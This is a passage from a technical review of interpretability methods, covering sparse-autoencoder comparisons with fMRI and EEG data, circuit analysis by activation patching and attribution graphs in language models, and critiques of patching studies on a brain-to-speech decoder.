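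In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used fMRI from eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. They matched every voxel in the visual cortex to the single most similar latent in six vision models, without fitting a regression to the latents. The average similarity was 0.243, compared with 0.337 for a fitted encoding model.

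| Study | Participants and stimuli | Network | Sparse compared with dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lepori and colleagues | 8 people, 200 spoken sentences | Gemma 2 2B | About equal |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 people, 27 spoken stories | GPT-2 XL | 0.304 and 0.310 |
| Zeng and Gallant | fMRI during spoken stories | Word embeddings | About equal |
| Mao and colleagues | 8 people, up to 10,000 photographs each | Six vision models | 0.243 (one latent per voxel) and 0.337 |

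Choosing the best of many latents inflates a score, but probably not by much here. Mao and colleagues choose from about 147,000 latents from a 12-layer vision transformer. If none were related to a voxel, the best correlation over 9,000 pictures would be only about 0.05.

A bigger problem is that the comparison of latents with voxels left out the ReLU, so the values were not sparse. Each value was a linear readout of the activation along one dictionary direction. A fitted linear encoder could have learned the same readout, but for one model, a ResNet, the encoder scored 0.190 and the single directions scored 0.231, so the encoder was probably a weak baseline for that model.

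### What the maps show about brain regions

Earlier work on the recordings that Lepori and colleagues used had found two main patterns in how voxels respond to sentences, one related to how hard a sentence is to process and the other to how abstract it is. For voxels that respond most to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as surprisal plus latents. For voxels that respond most to abstract or concrete sentences, adding the latents significantly improved prediction. In 156 of the 160 "abstract" voxels, the regression selected a latent for locations and scenes, with a negative weight. In 144, it selected one for emotions and relationships, with a positive weight. These weights fit the earlier abstractness pattern, but this is partly because the researchers had chosen the voxels for following it.

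They found a similar division within the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas that respond to language. Adding latents to surprisal did not significantly improve predictions in the middle frontal gyrus, but it improved them a lot in the temporal areas. In two other datasets, one of people reading sentences and one of people listening to stories, the gain was also smallest in the middle frontal gyrus and largest in the anterior temporal area.

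Some voxels responded reliably but followed neither of the two main patterns. Lepori and colleagues found a group of 32 of these voxels that shared ten latents, mostly concerned with people, emotions and pronouns. They then looked for the same combination in 1,490 similar voxels from anywhere in the left hemisphere. In five of the eight participants, 178 voxels matched, and 80% of these were in a part of the left temporoparietal junction that other studies link to thinking about other people's minds. Among voxels that the ten latents predicted well but with different signs, only 23% were in that region. The participants did no separate task to locate the region in their own brains, and three of them did not clearly show the pattern. Still, this is a good example of using a dictionary to find a new hypothesis to test.

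The most general latents also predicted the language network best. The first 128 latents of the Matryoshka SAE predicted it better than the remaining 30,000-plus combined. Lepori and colleagues see this as a deeper correspondence between brains and language models, but they also mention a simpler explanation, that a voxel blurs together hundreds of thousands of neurons. The regression may contribute too, because choosing from 30,000 candidates with only 160 sentences in each training set will produce many chance matches.

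Guo and colleagues used earlier neuroscience to work out where in the brain five kinds of meaning should matter most. The results broadly agreed with these expectations. Latents for concrete things best predicted responses in the posterior temporal cortex, those for emotion in the anterior temporal cortex, and those for space in the angular gyrus. Of 25 combinations of meaning and region, seven were significant, and six of those were among the ten they had expected (p = 0.007). Ratings of individual words for properties such as concreteness produced only two significant combinations.

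The paper has some reporting errors, though. It names eight significant combinations, not seven. It also reports that removing the semantic latents lowered the squared correlation by 0.14, although the full model's squared correlation was only 0.092. Refitting the regression without those latents gives a more believable fall in correlation, from 0.304 to 0.194.

In the visual cortex, Mao and colleagues found that the latents most similar to face, body, scene, word and food areas responded to pictures of those categories. Early layers of the networks matched early visual areas, and later layers mostly matched higher ones. Zeng and Gallant used their atoms to separate overlapping maps of time, space and number.

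### Unstable weights and misleading labels

Latents that tend to be active together make individual weights unreliable. Suppose a latent for emotions and another for relationships have identical values on every sentence in an experiment, and a voxel responds only to emotions, with a weight of 2. Ridge regression gives each latent a weight of about 1, because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is smaller for two weights of 1 (1² + 1² = 2) than for one weight of 2 (2² = 4). An L1 penalty is the same however the weight is divided, so the regression may keep either latent and drop the other. The predictions are equally good in every case, but the voxel could be labeled as responding to emotions, relationships or both.

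Lepori and colleagues tested for this by splitting their sentences into two halves and selecting latents separately in each. Across all the abstract and concrete voxels, 11 of the 15 most frequently selected latents were the same in both halves. The overlap was much lower for individual voxels. On average, only 24% of the latents selected in either half appeared in both for abstract voxels, and 19% for concrete ones. That is well above chance with 32,000 latents, but it makes a map for a whole population of voxels far more trustworthy than a label on one of them. Both halves used the same SAE, so this test does not include the further variation that comes from retraining it.

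A latent's name can also be wrong. Lepori and colleagues' models most often selected two latents, one of which activates on the first token of a text. Its average over a sentence depends mainly on the number of tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, so a sentence with more tokens contained rarer words that the language model split up. Someone who looked only at the list of selected latents might have concluded that the brain was responding to the beginnings of sentences.

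Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 sort latents into semantic, syntactic and other types, and two graduate students checked 500 per layer. The students moved 11% of the latents that GPT-4 had labelled semantic to other types. This lowered the correlation for semantic latents only from 0.285 to 0.274, so labelling errors don't explain the main result.

Semantic latents alone account for 88% of the variance that the full model explains, but only 52% is unique to them. The latents of all the other types together reached a correlation of 0.189. Many properties of stories vary together, so latents for one type of property can stand in for latents for another.

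### When position alone looks like decoding

Position in a text is one of those properties. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, recorded one person reading stories shown one word at a time. They randomly varied the font, size, colour and spacing so that a word did not always look the same. They use a brain decoder to try to match the half second of EEG after each word appears to Llama-3.1-8B's activation for that word. An optional transformer combines the EEG from the current word with that from earlier words in the same run of about 600 words, and it also receives a learned vector for each word's position.

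In October 2026, the same researchers repeated the experiment for every layer of Llama in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, using about 51 hours of recordings. They measured how often the correct word was among the decoder's top ten choices from the same passage, and subtracted the rate for shuffled predictions. With the transformer, the largest difference was 16.8 percentage points, at layer 2.

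They then replaced all the EEG with a fixed placeholder, so that only position could vary. The decoder still gained between 2.3 and 3.6 points at every layer above the input embedding. At the input embedding, where the activation depends only on the word itself, the gain was zero. The deeper activations also reflect the preceding text, and presumably change with position in ways the transformer can learn. Subtracting the position-only result reduced the gain at layer 2 to 14.0 points. Most of the decoding therefore came from the EEG, but a study without this control would have overstated the EEG's contribution by about a fifth.

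A similar control measures how much of a result comes from recognising the passage. Marquardt and colleagues drew the candidate words from many passages and replaced each prediction with one made for a random other word in the same run. Even without the transformer, when the decoder received only half a second of EEG at a time, it kept a gain of up to 7.2 points. Most of this effect seems to come from the text rather than from how the electrodes sat on a particular day. When the replacement predictions came from nearby passages, those recorded in a different session worked about three-quarters as well as those from the same session.

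An encoding model needs the same protection, because fMRI signals drift and a story's content changes over time. When Lepori and colleagues repeated their analysis on stories, they excluded the first 100 seconds of each from scoring because responses can ramp up there. They also compared their predictions with a baseline that shifted the data in time, which preserves slow trends but breaks the connection with individual words. A regression on time since the start of the story would be another simple baseline.

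### What good prediction says about the brain

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from an encoding model that passes these checks. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* warns against inferring that the brain predicts upcoming words merely because a network trained to predict them also predicts brain activity well. *Linguistics and human brain*, a review, notes that simple word statistics could predict activity during syntactic processing without any parsing. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* that non-robust methods and overlooked confounds can make models appear aligned with the brain.

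Mao and colleagues found that the latent most similar to the brain's food area also resembled early visual cortex, and suggested that recognising food relies heavily on low-level information. Another possibility is that photographs of food tend to share colours and close-up framing, which early visual areas would respond to even if they don't help people recognise food.

Lepori and colleagues include a control that pairs each sentence's brain response with the wrong sentence's latents, and all their models outperform it. This rules out the explanation that the regression is flexible enough to fit anything. It doesn't rule out a confound in the sentences themselves, because mismatching the sentences also removes the confound.

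In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three models that process video, sound and text, and used their latents to predict the brain responses of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. Zeroing the latents most closely related to brain activity weakened the predictions more than zeroing equally active control latents. In one model, it also lowered accuracy on a question-answering benchmark by 9.6 points. So the latents that predict brain responses can also matter to the artificial network, but, as with POYO+, ablation cannot show what the brain itself uses.

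Adding latents to surprisal improved predictions of responses in the anterior temporal cortex in three datasets. If surprisal measures processing difficulty well, this is good evidence that the region responds to more than difficulty. Identifying what else it responds to requires new stimuli. For the voxels near the temporoparietal junction, researchers could write pairs of sentences matched for length, word frequency and surprisal, with only one sentence in each pair about people, and test whether the responses differ in new participants.

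## Circuit analysis: finding the parts that cause an output

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Ablating a single latent can show that the output depends on it. In circuit analysis, researchers try to find all the parts involved and how each affects the next.

Circuit analysis starts with a narrow behaviour and a number that measures it. For the monkey decoder, the behaviour could be recognising a leftward reach, and the measure could be the logit for left minus the logit for right. The researcher pairs inputs that differ in one respect, swaps each part's activations between them, and ranks the parts by how much the swap changes the measure. The top-ranked parts form a candidate circuit. The researcher disables everything else to see whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour alone, then disables only the circuit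 to see whether the behaviour disappears.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs. The clean run uses the original input. The corrupted run uses an input that lacks the signal behind the behaviour. The third run repeats one of these runs but replaces one part's activation with its value from the other run, then computes everything downstream as usual.

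If M is the measure, and the researcher inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run, the share of the behaviour restored is

R = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 4 for a leftward reach and 0 for a clip of the monkey at rest. If inserting one activation from the reach raises the resting clip's logit difference to 3, that activation restores 75% of the behaviour. This procedure, called denoising, tests whether a part is sufficient. To test whether the part is necessary, noising inserts its activation from the resting clip into the run on the reach.

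### Two units that back each other up

Noising and denoising can give opposite answers. Suppose the decoder has two units, a and b, which both equal 1 during a leftward reach and 0 at rest, and the logit difference is

4 · [a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1)].

The ReLU term cancels the second unit's contribution when both are active, so one active unit has the same effect as two.

| Noising the leftward reach | a | b | Logit difference |
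|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Patch a | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Patch b | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Patch both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching both units together produces the full effect, but patching either one alone doesn't change the score, so a researcher who tested the units one at a time would discard the only two that matter. Denoising would have found them, because inserting either unit's clean value into the resting clip raises the score from 0 to 4.

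If the logit difference were instead 4 · ReLU(a + b − 1), the network would need both units. Noising either one would destroy the behaviour, but denoising only one would not restore any of it. It therefore helps to run both noising and denoising, and to patch likely backups together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 30 units have over a billion subsets.

### From single activations to paths

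A transformer's attention step has several heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. Patching a head's output changes the input to every later part of the model. Path patching is more selective. Each part's input is a sum of earlier outputs from the residual stream, so a researcher can change one term of that sum for one part and leave it unchanged for the others.

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what the parts represent. If a unit represents only the direction of a reach, replacing its activation during one leftward reach with its activation during another should not change the model's behaviour, even if the second reach was faster or took place on another day. The researcher makes every swap that should be harmless under the hypothesis and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. The full method handles every path from input to output separately.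 Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes this impractical.

Several methods automate the search. ACDC removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the output. Attribution patching takes much less computation. It multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the measure, which estimates every connection's effect from a single forward and backward pass, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026). But in the backup example the slope at the clean input is zero for both units, so the estimate misses them. Averaging the slope between the resting input and the clean one gives each unit an effect of 2, for the correct total of 4. Variants that use integrated gradients take this kind of average. Other methods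 train a mask that switches connections on or off.

These searches all need a chosen behaviour. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) instead use methods from brain imaging to map all of a model's heads in advance. They base the maps on the strength of the connections in the weights and the correlations between the heads' activity, and present them as a source of hypotheses to test causally.

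### Circuits built from latents

Heads and feed-forward steps do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. Sparse feature circuits, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, use SAE latents as nodes instead. Transcoders make it easier to trace an effect from latent to latent through a feed-forward step. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses transcoders to trace circuits in an image-generating model. Its transcoders reconstructed the outputs of feed-forward steps about as well as SAEs of the same sparsity, or slightly better.

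Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a language model's feed-forward steps with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their actual values, which makes the direct effect of latent s on latent t linear:

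A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t).

Here a(s) is the activation of the source s, and w(s→t) is the sum over all linear paths from s to t. The result is an attribution graph, in which the incoming edges of a latent add up to its value before thresholding.

In one example, the model completes the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N by writing "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words, and each passes through latents that promote that word's first letter. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

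On a test set that left out easy predictions, a replacement model built with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same top next word as the original only 50% of the time. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back what the replacement misses as error nodes, so that the output matches exactly. These nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show where their contribution came from. Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show why the model moved information from one token to another. When the researchers changed latents in the original model, the effects generally agreed with the graphs.

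A cross-layer transcoder may also show two of the model's steps as one in the graph, because one early latent that writes to several layers can incur a smaller sparsity penalty than a chain of latents. Georg Lange and others argue in a 2026 post, cited in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), that training encourages these transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits.

| Method | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Any chosen activations | None; a swap affects everything downstream |
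| Path patching | Usually attention heads | Chosen routes from one part to another |
| Causal scrubbing | Parts named in the hypothesis | Every path from input to output |
| Automated discovery | Heads and feed-forward steps | One part's output as another part reads it |
| Sparse feature circuits | SAE latents and reconstruction errors | Estimated effect of one latent on another |
| Attribution graphs | Active transcoder latents, input tokens, errors and outputs | Linear effects for one prompt |

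Circuit tracing has spread quickly since then. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for popular open models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents and traced circuits through them directly. Using neurons avoids reconstruction error and may suit models trained on brain recordings when there is too little data to train a stable dictionary.

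### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit supplies the missing name at the end of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small gives the correct name, here "Mary", a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Its corrupted sentences had the same structure but used three different names instead of repeating one.

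Path patching, applied backwards from the output, identified three Name Mover Heads that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Four S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John". The S-Inhibition Heads depend on Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads, which detect that "John" has already appeared. The Induction Heads use information from Previous Token Heads. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the correct answer, perhaps keeping the model from being overconfident.

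When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads took over, much like the second unit in the example above. The researchers suggest that the model learned to have backups because training randomly switched off parts of it.

With the other heads held at their average values, the circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure of its faithfulness. To test whether the circuit was complete, the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If it was complete, both scores should fall by about the same amount. The circuit passed this test when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but a targeted search found sets for which the two scores differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads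 was less complete but more faithful, missing the full model's score by 0.1 instead of 0.46.

The circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it prefer the wrong name more often. An extra sentence about Mary raised the rate of this error from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. The explanation leaves out the feed-forward steps, but the model failed when the researchers removed all of them after the first layer.

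Later work made the circuit look less definite. Miller and colleagues found that its faithfulness score could fall below 0% or exceed 100% when measured in other reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had specified connections between heads but tested whole heads. Testing only those connections, at the specified token positions, gave a median score well above 100%. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and the circuit matched the model on average but not in many individual cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found sentences from the original task, some in romantic contexts, on which the circuit and the model gave very different outputs.

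*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on sentences that repeat both names. The circuit did much better than the full model because it kept suppressing the subject's name when the full model divided its attention. This mismatch makes the circuit a poor explanation of what the model does on these sentences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. The original circuit may therefore combine two somewhat different ones.

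*Beyond Patching* (2026) supports Wang and colleagues' account. It used a gradient-based method that did not target this task and found seven heads specific to it. Six of the seven were among the original 26. Seven heads chosen at random would include about one of those 26.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models of about a billion active parameters and found that the most important kind of head for the task differed in each. It also found that removing groups of heads together can reveal effects that separate tests miss. In Pythia 1B, one of the three models, removing five heads that looked like Name Movers raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and removing five that looked like S-Inhibition Heads lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points, about twice the 26-point drop expected from adding the separate effects.

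Retraining a model can change the circuit it uses for a task. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu trained a small language model six times with different random seeds. All six versions learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, but each used different attention heads. A circuit found in one brain decoder may therefore not match the one in a retrained copy, even if both were trained on the same recordings.

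### Several circuits that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In it, they found 85 circuits that each solved the task perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a sequence of logic gates in 536 ways.

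The median number of valid explanations rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. If the same holds for larger networks, circuits in a single-task brain decoder may be particularly ambiguous.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They trained a mask to find a circuit for the indirect-object task, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit chose the correct name every time.

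GPT-2 may not normally use both circuits. When the researchers removed only the first circuit's connections, accuracy was 46%, about chance, even though more than 90% of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 connections shared by the two circuits are essential, or the other remaining connections interfere with the second circuit. So a circuit that works in isolation isn't necessarily an independent backup in the intact network. Training a mask may also assemble a working solution from parts that the model normally uses differently.

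Different circuits can also reflect the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using common or rare words. The circuits looked specialised for word frequency, but each also worked on words of other frequencies. Connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. The method did detect specialisation in small transformers that used separate parts for two rules. If a shared brain decoder appears to use different circuits for two patients, researchers should test each circuit on the other patient's recordings before concluding that the computations differ.

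Some circuits are more repeatable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search with three sets of examples in four language models, and between 80% and 100% of the combined connections were shared. Random circuits of the same size did far worse. This is good evidence that the search is stable, but it doesn't rule out alternatives like those of Chen and colleagues, because nothing in the search favoured finding a different answer.

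### Swaps that mislead

A patch can create a combination of activations that the network never produces. In the backup example, a and b are always equal on real clips, so patching one puts the decoder in an artificial state. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a related illusion, in which patching a direction in the activation switches on a dormant pathway.

Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 1 for left and −1 for right, but later layers ignore it. The second strongly affects the output but is always 0. A researcher takes the activation for right, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the same component of the activation for left, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1), so the second number is now active and the output may change to "left". The diagonal seems to carry the decision, although neither number contributed to it before the patch.

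The replacement value also matters. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer built from a known program, in which one connection carried only token positions. Setting the connection to zero broke the program, but swapping in its value from another input changed nothing, because both inputs had the same positions. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. The same question applies to electrode positions in an EEG model.

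The choice of measure also affects the result. In another of Xu's models, OLMoE, removing the S-Inhibition Heads barely changed accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. A circuit's size depends on how faithful researchers require it to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a version trained to resist adversarial inputs. The two needed equally large circuits at 85% faithfulness, but the ordinary model needed a larger one above that.

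The worse of two circuits may even have the higher faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same method. In one setting, when faithfulness ranked a pair wrongly, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on new examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected parts, rather than only the selected ones, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 points. Studies should therefore test exactly the circuit they describe, on new data and with more than one replacement value.

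### When no clean matched pair exists

For continuous outputs, the researcher can replace the logit difference with the prediction itself, such as running speed. The formula for R still works, but it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted predictions are close. If they are 10 and 9.9 cm/s, a patch that shifts the prediction by 1 cm/s gets a score of 1,000%. Miller and colleagues saw individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent even in language models. It is safer to report the effect in cm/s, or to average the numerator and denominator over many pairs before dividing.

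A spectrogram has many outputs, and a patch may change them in an unrelated way. If y is the list of outputs, a suitable measure is

R = (y_patched − y_corrupted) · (y_clean − y_corrupted) / ‖y_clean − y_corrupted‖².

Suppose the corrupted output is (0, 0), the clean output is (4, 0) and the patched output is (2, 3). The patch restores 50% of the difference between the corrupted and clean outputs, but it also moves the output 3 units perpendicular to that difference. Reporting both numbers lets readers tell a partial repair from general disruption.

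Brain recordings also don't come in pairs that differ in only one way, as two sentences can differ by a single name. A leftward and a rightward reach may differ in speed, posture, alertness and eye position, and neurons fire differently even when the same movement is repeated. Editing a recording creates a pair that differs only by the edit, but the edited signal may be unlike anything the model was trained on, and the size of the edit can dominate the result, as Cao and colleagues found with EEG filters.

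Causal scrubbing suggests an alternative that uses only real recordings. For each leftward reach, the researcher could insert activations from many rightward reaches in the same session, then from many other leftward reaches. The leftward replacements show how much the output changes when direction stays the same, so subtracting their average effect from that of the rightward replacements gives a better estimate of the effect of direction. If the monkey also looks where it reaches, the researcher should match the replacement clips for eye position as far as possible.

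Clips from the same animal are not independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling animals or patients. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* warns that estimates from a fixed number of samples can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypothesis as they go. Choosing the circuit using data from some animals or patients and testing it on data from others would reduce that risk.

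Differences in timing also complicate swaps between recordings. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that existing discovery methods treat a circuit as the same at every token position. But one reach may begin 200 milliseconds after the cue and another 400, so swapping activations at the same time after the cue could replace movement with preparation. Aligning clips to the start of the movement helps. In POYO+, the number of neuron tokens also changes between sessions, so the fixed set of summary tokens is a better place to patch. In a recurrent decoder, a swapped state affects every later time step, so each step needs its own node.

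## Patching experiments in brain-to-speech decoders

Brain recordings rarely come in pairs that differ in only one respect, but the *VocalMind* (2025) dataset comes close. One participant with electrodes inside the brain spoke 100 Mandarin sentences aloud, mouthed them silently (mimed speech) and imagined saying them, twice in each mode. One group of researchers has used these recordings in two patching studies of a brain-to-speech decoder, the first in February 2026. The second, *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta, September 2026), examines single units more closely. In both studies, the researchers looked for the parts of the decoder that carry information from one mode of speech that helps with another. This matters because many people who need a speech prosthesis can't speak aloud.

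The decoder works in three steps. A convolution with 64 channels summarises short stretches of the signal. Three layers of gated recurrent units (GRUs) then combine information over longer periods. In each layer, 256 units process the recording forwards and 256 backwards, giving 512 outputs at every time step. Finally, a linear head turns these outputs into a spectrogram with 80 frequency bands. A separate network converts the spectrogram into sound.

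Mimed and imagined speech are silent, so the target spectrogram has to come from the sentence spoken aloud. The researchers score each prediction by its correlation with the target over all times and frequencies. In the February study, the baseline correlations were 0.752 for vocalised speech, 0.725 for imagined speech and 0.569 for mimed speech. Surprisingly, imagined speech scored higher than mimed speech, which involves real movements of the mouth. The imagined score also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.10 compared with 0.01 for vocalised speech.

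### Replacing a whole layer

The February study began by replacing all of a layer's activations. When the researchers inserted activations from a vocalised sentence into a run on the same sentence when imagined, the correlation was 0.954. Inserting imagined activations into a vocalised run gave only 0.177. They concluded that vocalised activations are both sufficient and necessary for good decoding, and that the gap between modes comes mainly from how the decoder organises information, not from the quality of the recordings.

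This experiment can't support the second conclusion. If C is the convolution, G the recurrent layers and H the head, the decoder's output for a recording x is H(G(C(x))). Replacing C(x_imagined) with C(x_vocalised) gives

H(G(C(x_vocalised))),

which is the decoder's ordinary output for the vocalised recording. Nothing from the imagined recording remains. Replacing the whole recurrent output has the same effect, so the result can't show which layer matters. The patch amounts to switching the input, and a better input could explain the better score. In a network with skip connections, some of the original recording could bypass the replaced layer, and the experiment would be more informative.

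The numbers fit this explanation. Vocalised activations gave the same score, 0.954, whether the receiving sentence was imagined or mimed. Mimed activations gave 0.534 and imagined ones 0.177. These look like one decoder's scores on the three kinds of recording, probably a decoder trained on vocalised speech. But that decoder should score close to the baseline of 0.752 on vocalised speech, and 0.954 is much higher, possibly because the patching runs included sentences from its training data.

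Maghsoudi, Chillale and Shamma (2026), in *Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech*, ran a similar test without patching. They trained decoders on one mode of speech in the VocalMind recordings and tested them on the others. A linear decoder trained on vocalised speech did best on vocalised recordings, then mimed, then imagined. One trained on mimed speech did equally well on mimed and vocalised recordings, and worse on imagined ones.

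In their explanation, each recording is a sum of different kinds of brain activity. Imagined speech contains planning activity, mimed speech adds activity related to moving the mouth, and vocalised speech also adds the response to hearing one's own voice. A decoder trained on mimed speech therefore lacks part of the signal it was trained on when it receives imagined speech, while the extra activity in vocalised speech does little harm. On this account, the modes differ before the decoder processes the recordings.

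The February study also blended the activations from two modes in different proportions. Decoding quality changed smoothly from one end to the other, which the researchers took as evidence that the modes lie on a shared continuum inside the decoder. But the decoder computes a continuous function, so blending any two activations would change its output gradually, even if one came from random noise. At the recurrent output, only the linear head remains, and a blend with a share α from the donor gives

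ŷ(α) = (1 − α) · ŷ_target + α · ŷ_donor.

This is simply a mixture of two finished spectrograms.

### Replacing part of a layer

Partial patches are more informative because the rest of the layer still comes from the original recording. The February study divided the 64 channels into four groups and the recurrent activity into three time windows. The table gives the correlation after each patch and what share of the gap between no patch (0.177) and a full patch (0.954) it closed.

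| Part replaced | Vocalised into imagined | Share of gap restored | Imagined into vocalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 0.954 | 100% | 0.177 |
| First group of channels | 0.576 | 51% | 0.940 |
| Second group | 0.535 | 46% | 0.935 |
| Third group (channels 32 to 48) | 0.659 | 62% | 0.932 |
| Fourth group | 0.503 | 42% | 0.934 |
| Early time window | 0.450 | 35% | 0.698 |
| Middle time window | 0.427 | 32% | 0.694 |
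| Late time window | 0.402 | 29% | 0.686 |

The researchers identified channels 32 to 48 and an early-to-middle time window as the main carriers of the information. Those channels closed the largest share of the gap, but every other group closed at least 42% of it. The shares for the four groups add up to about 200%, which suggests that the groups carry much of the same information. That overlap would also explain why replacing any one group in a vocalised sentence had little effect.

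The evidence for a special time window is weaker. Patching each window recovered about a third of the gap in imagined sentences and removed about a third in vocalised ones. If the researchers patched the recurrent output, as in the September study, the design alone would produce this result. The head converts each time step separately, so patching a third of the time steps replaces a third of the spectrogram with the donor's.

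The measured effect of a patch also depends on the baseline. Every partial patch made decoding worse than the imagined-speech baseline of 0.725. The baseline of 0.177 is appropriate only if the scores come from a decoder trained on vocalised speech, which the whole-layer results suggest they do.

The researchers then used a form of causal scrubbing, preserving either the part they had identified or a random part of the same size. When they patched vocalised activations into imagined sentences, the identified channels gave a correlation of 0.666, compared with 0.564 for random channels. The identified time window gave 0.462, compared with 0.398 for a random one. In the opposite direction, the identified parts did no better than random ones in correlation (0.575 for both sets of channels, and 0.456 against 0.460 for the time window), but they gave somewhat lower spectral distortion.

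The random control makes this the best evidence in the February study, and a difference of 0.10 is not trivial. However, random channels score close to the average of the four groups in the table, 0.568, and the identified channels score close to the best group. Unless the researchers chose the channels on one set of sentences and tested them on another, the comparison may show only that the best of four groups scores above the average.

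### Single units and small groups

The September study has a clearer design. For each pair of modes, Maghsoudi and colleagues trained a decoder on the target mode and ran recordings of the same sentence in both modes through it. They replaced the activations of chosen units at every time step with those from the donor recording, then measured the change in correlation. They used six-fold cross-validation on 200 recordings per mode and patched only held-out recordings.

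Single units had little effect, around 0.0001 on average. Maghsoudi and colleagues then ranked the units by average effect and patched the top k together. For mimed and imagined targets, the correlation rose at first and then fell as k increased. The peak generally came at a smaller k in the recurrent layer than in the convolution. Vocalised speech was the best donor, and no donor improved the decoding of vocalised speech. They conclude that small groups of units carry useful information between modes and that adding more units causes interference.

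Keeping the test recordings out of training protects against overfitting the decoder, but the ranking of units can still be overfitted. The paper describes no further split between the recordings used to rank the units and those used to score the groups. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) warns that using the same data for selection and evaluation, known as double dipping, can distort results.

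Suppose none of the 512 recurrent units has a real effect, but noise gives their measured averages a standard deviation of 0.0001. The 20 highest-ranked units will have an average measured effect of about 0.0002. If the effects add up, patching all 20 will appear to raise the correlation by about 0.004 on the same recordings, but the expected gain on new recordings is zero. Adding more units will eventually lower the score again, because units with negative measured effects come last in the ranking.

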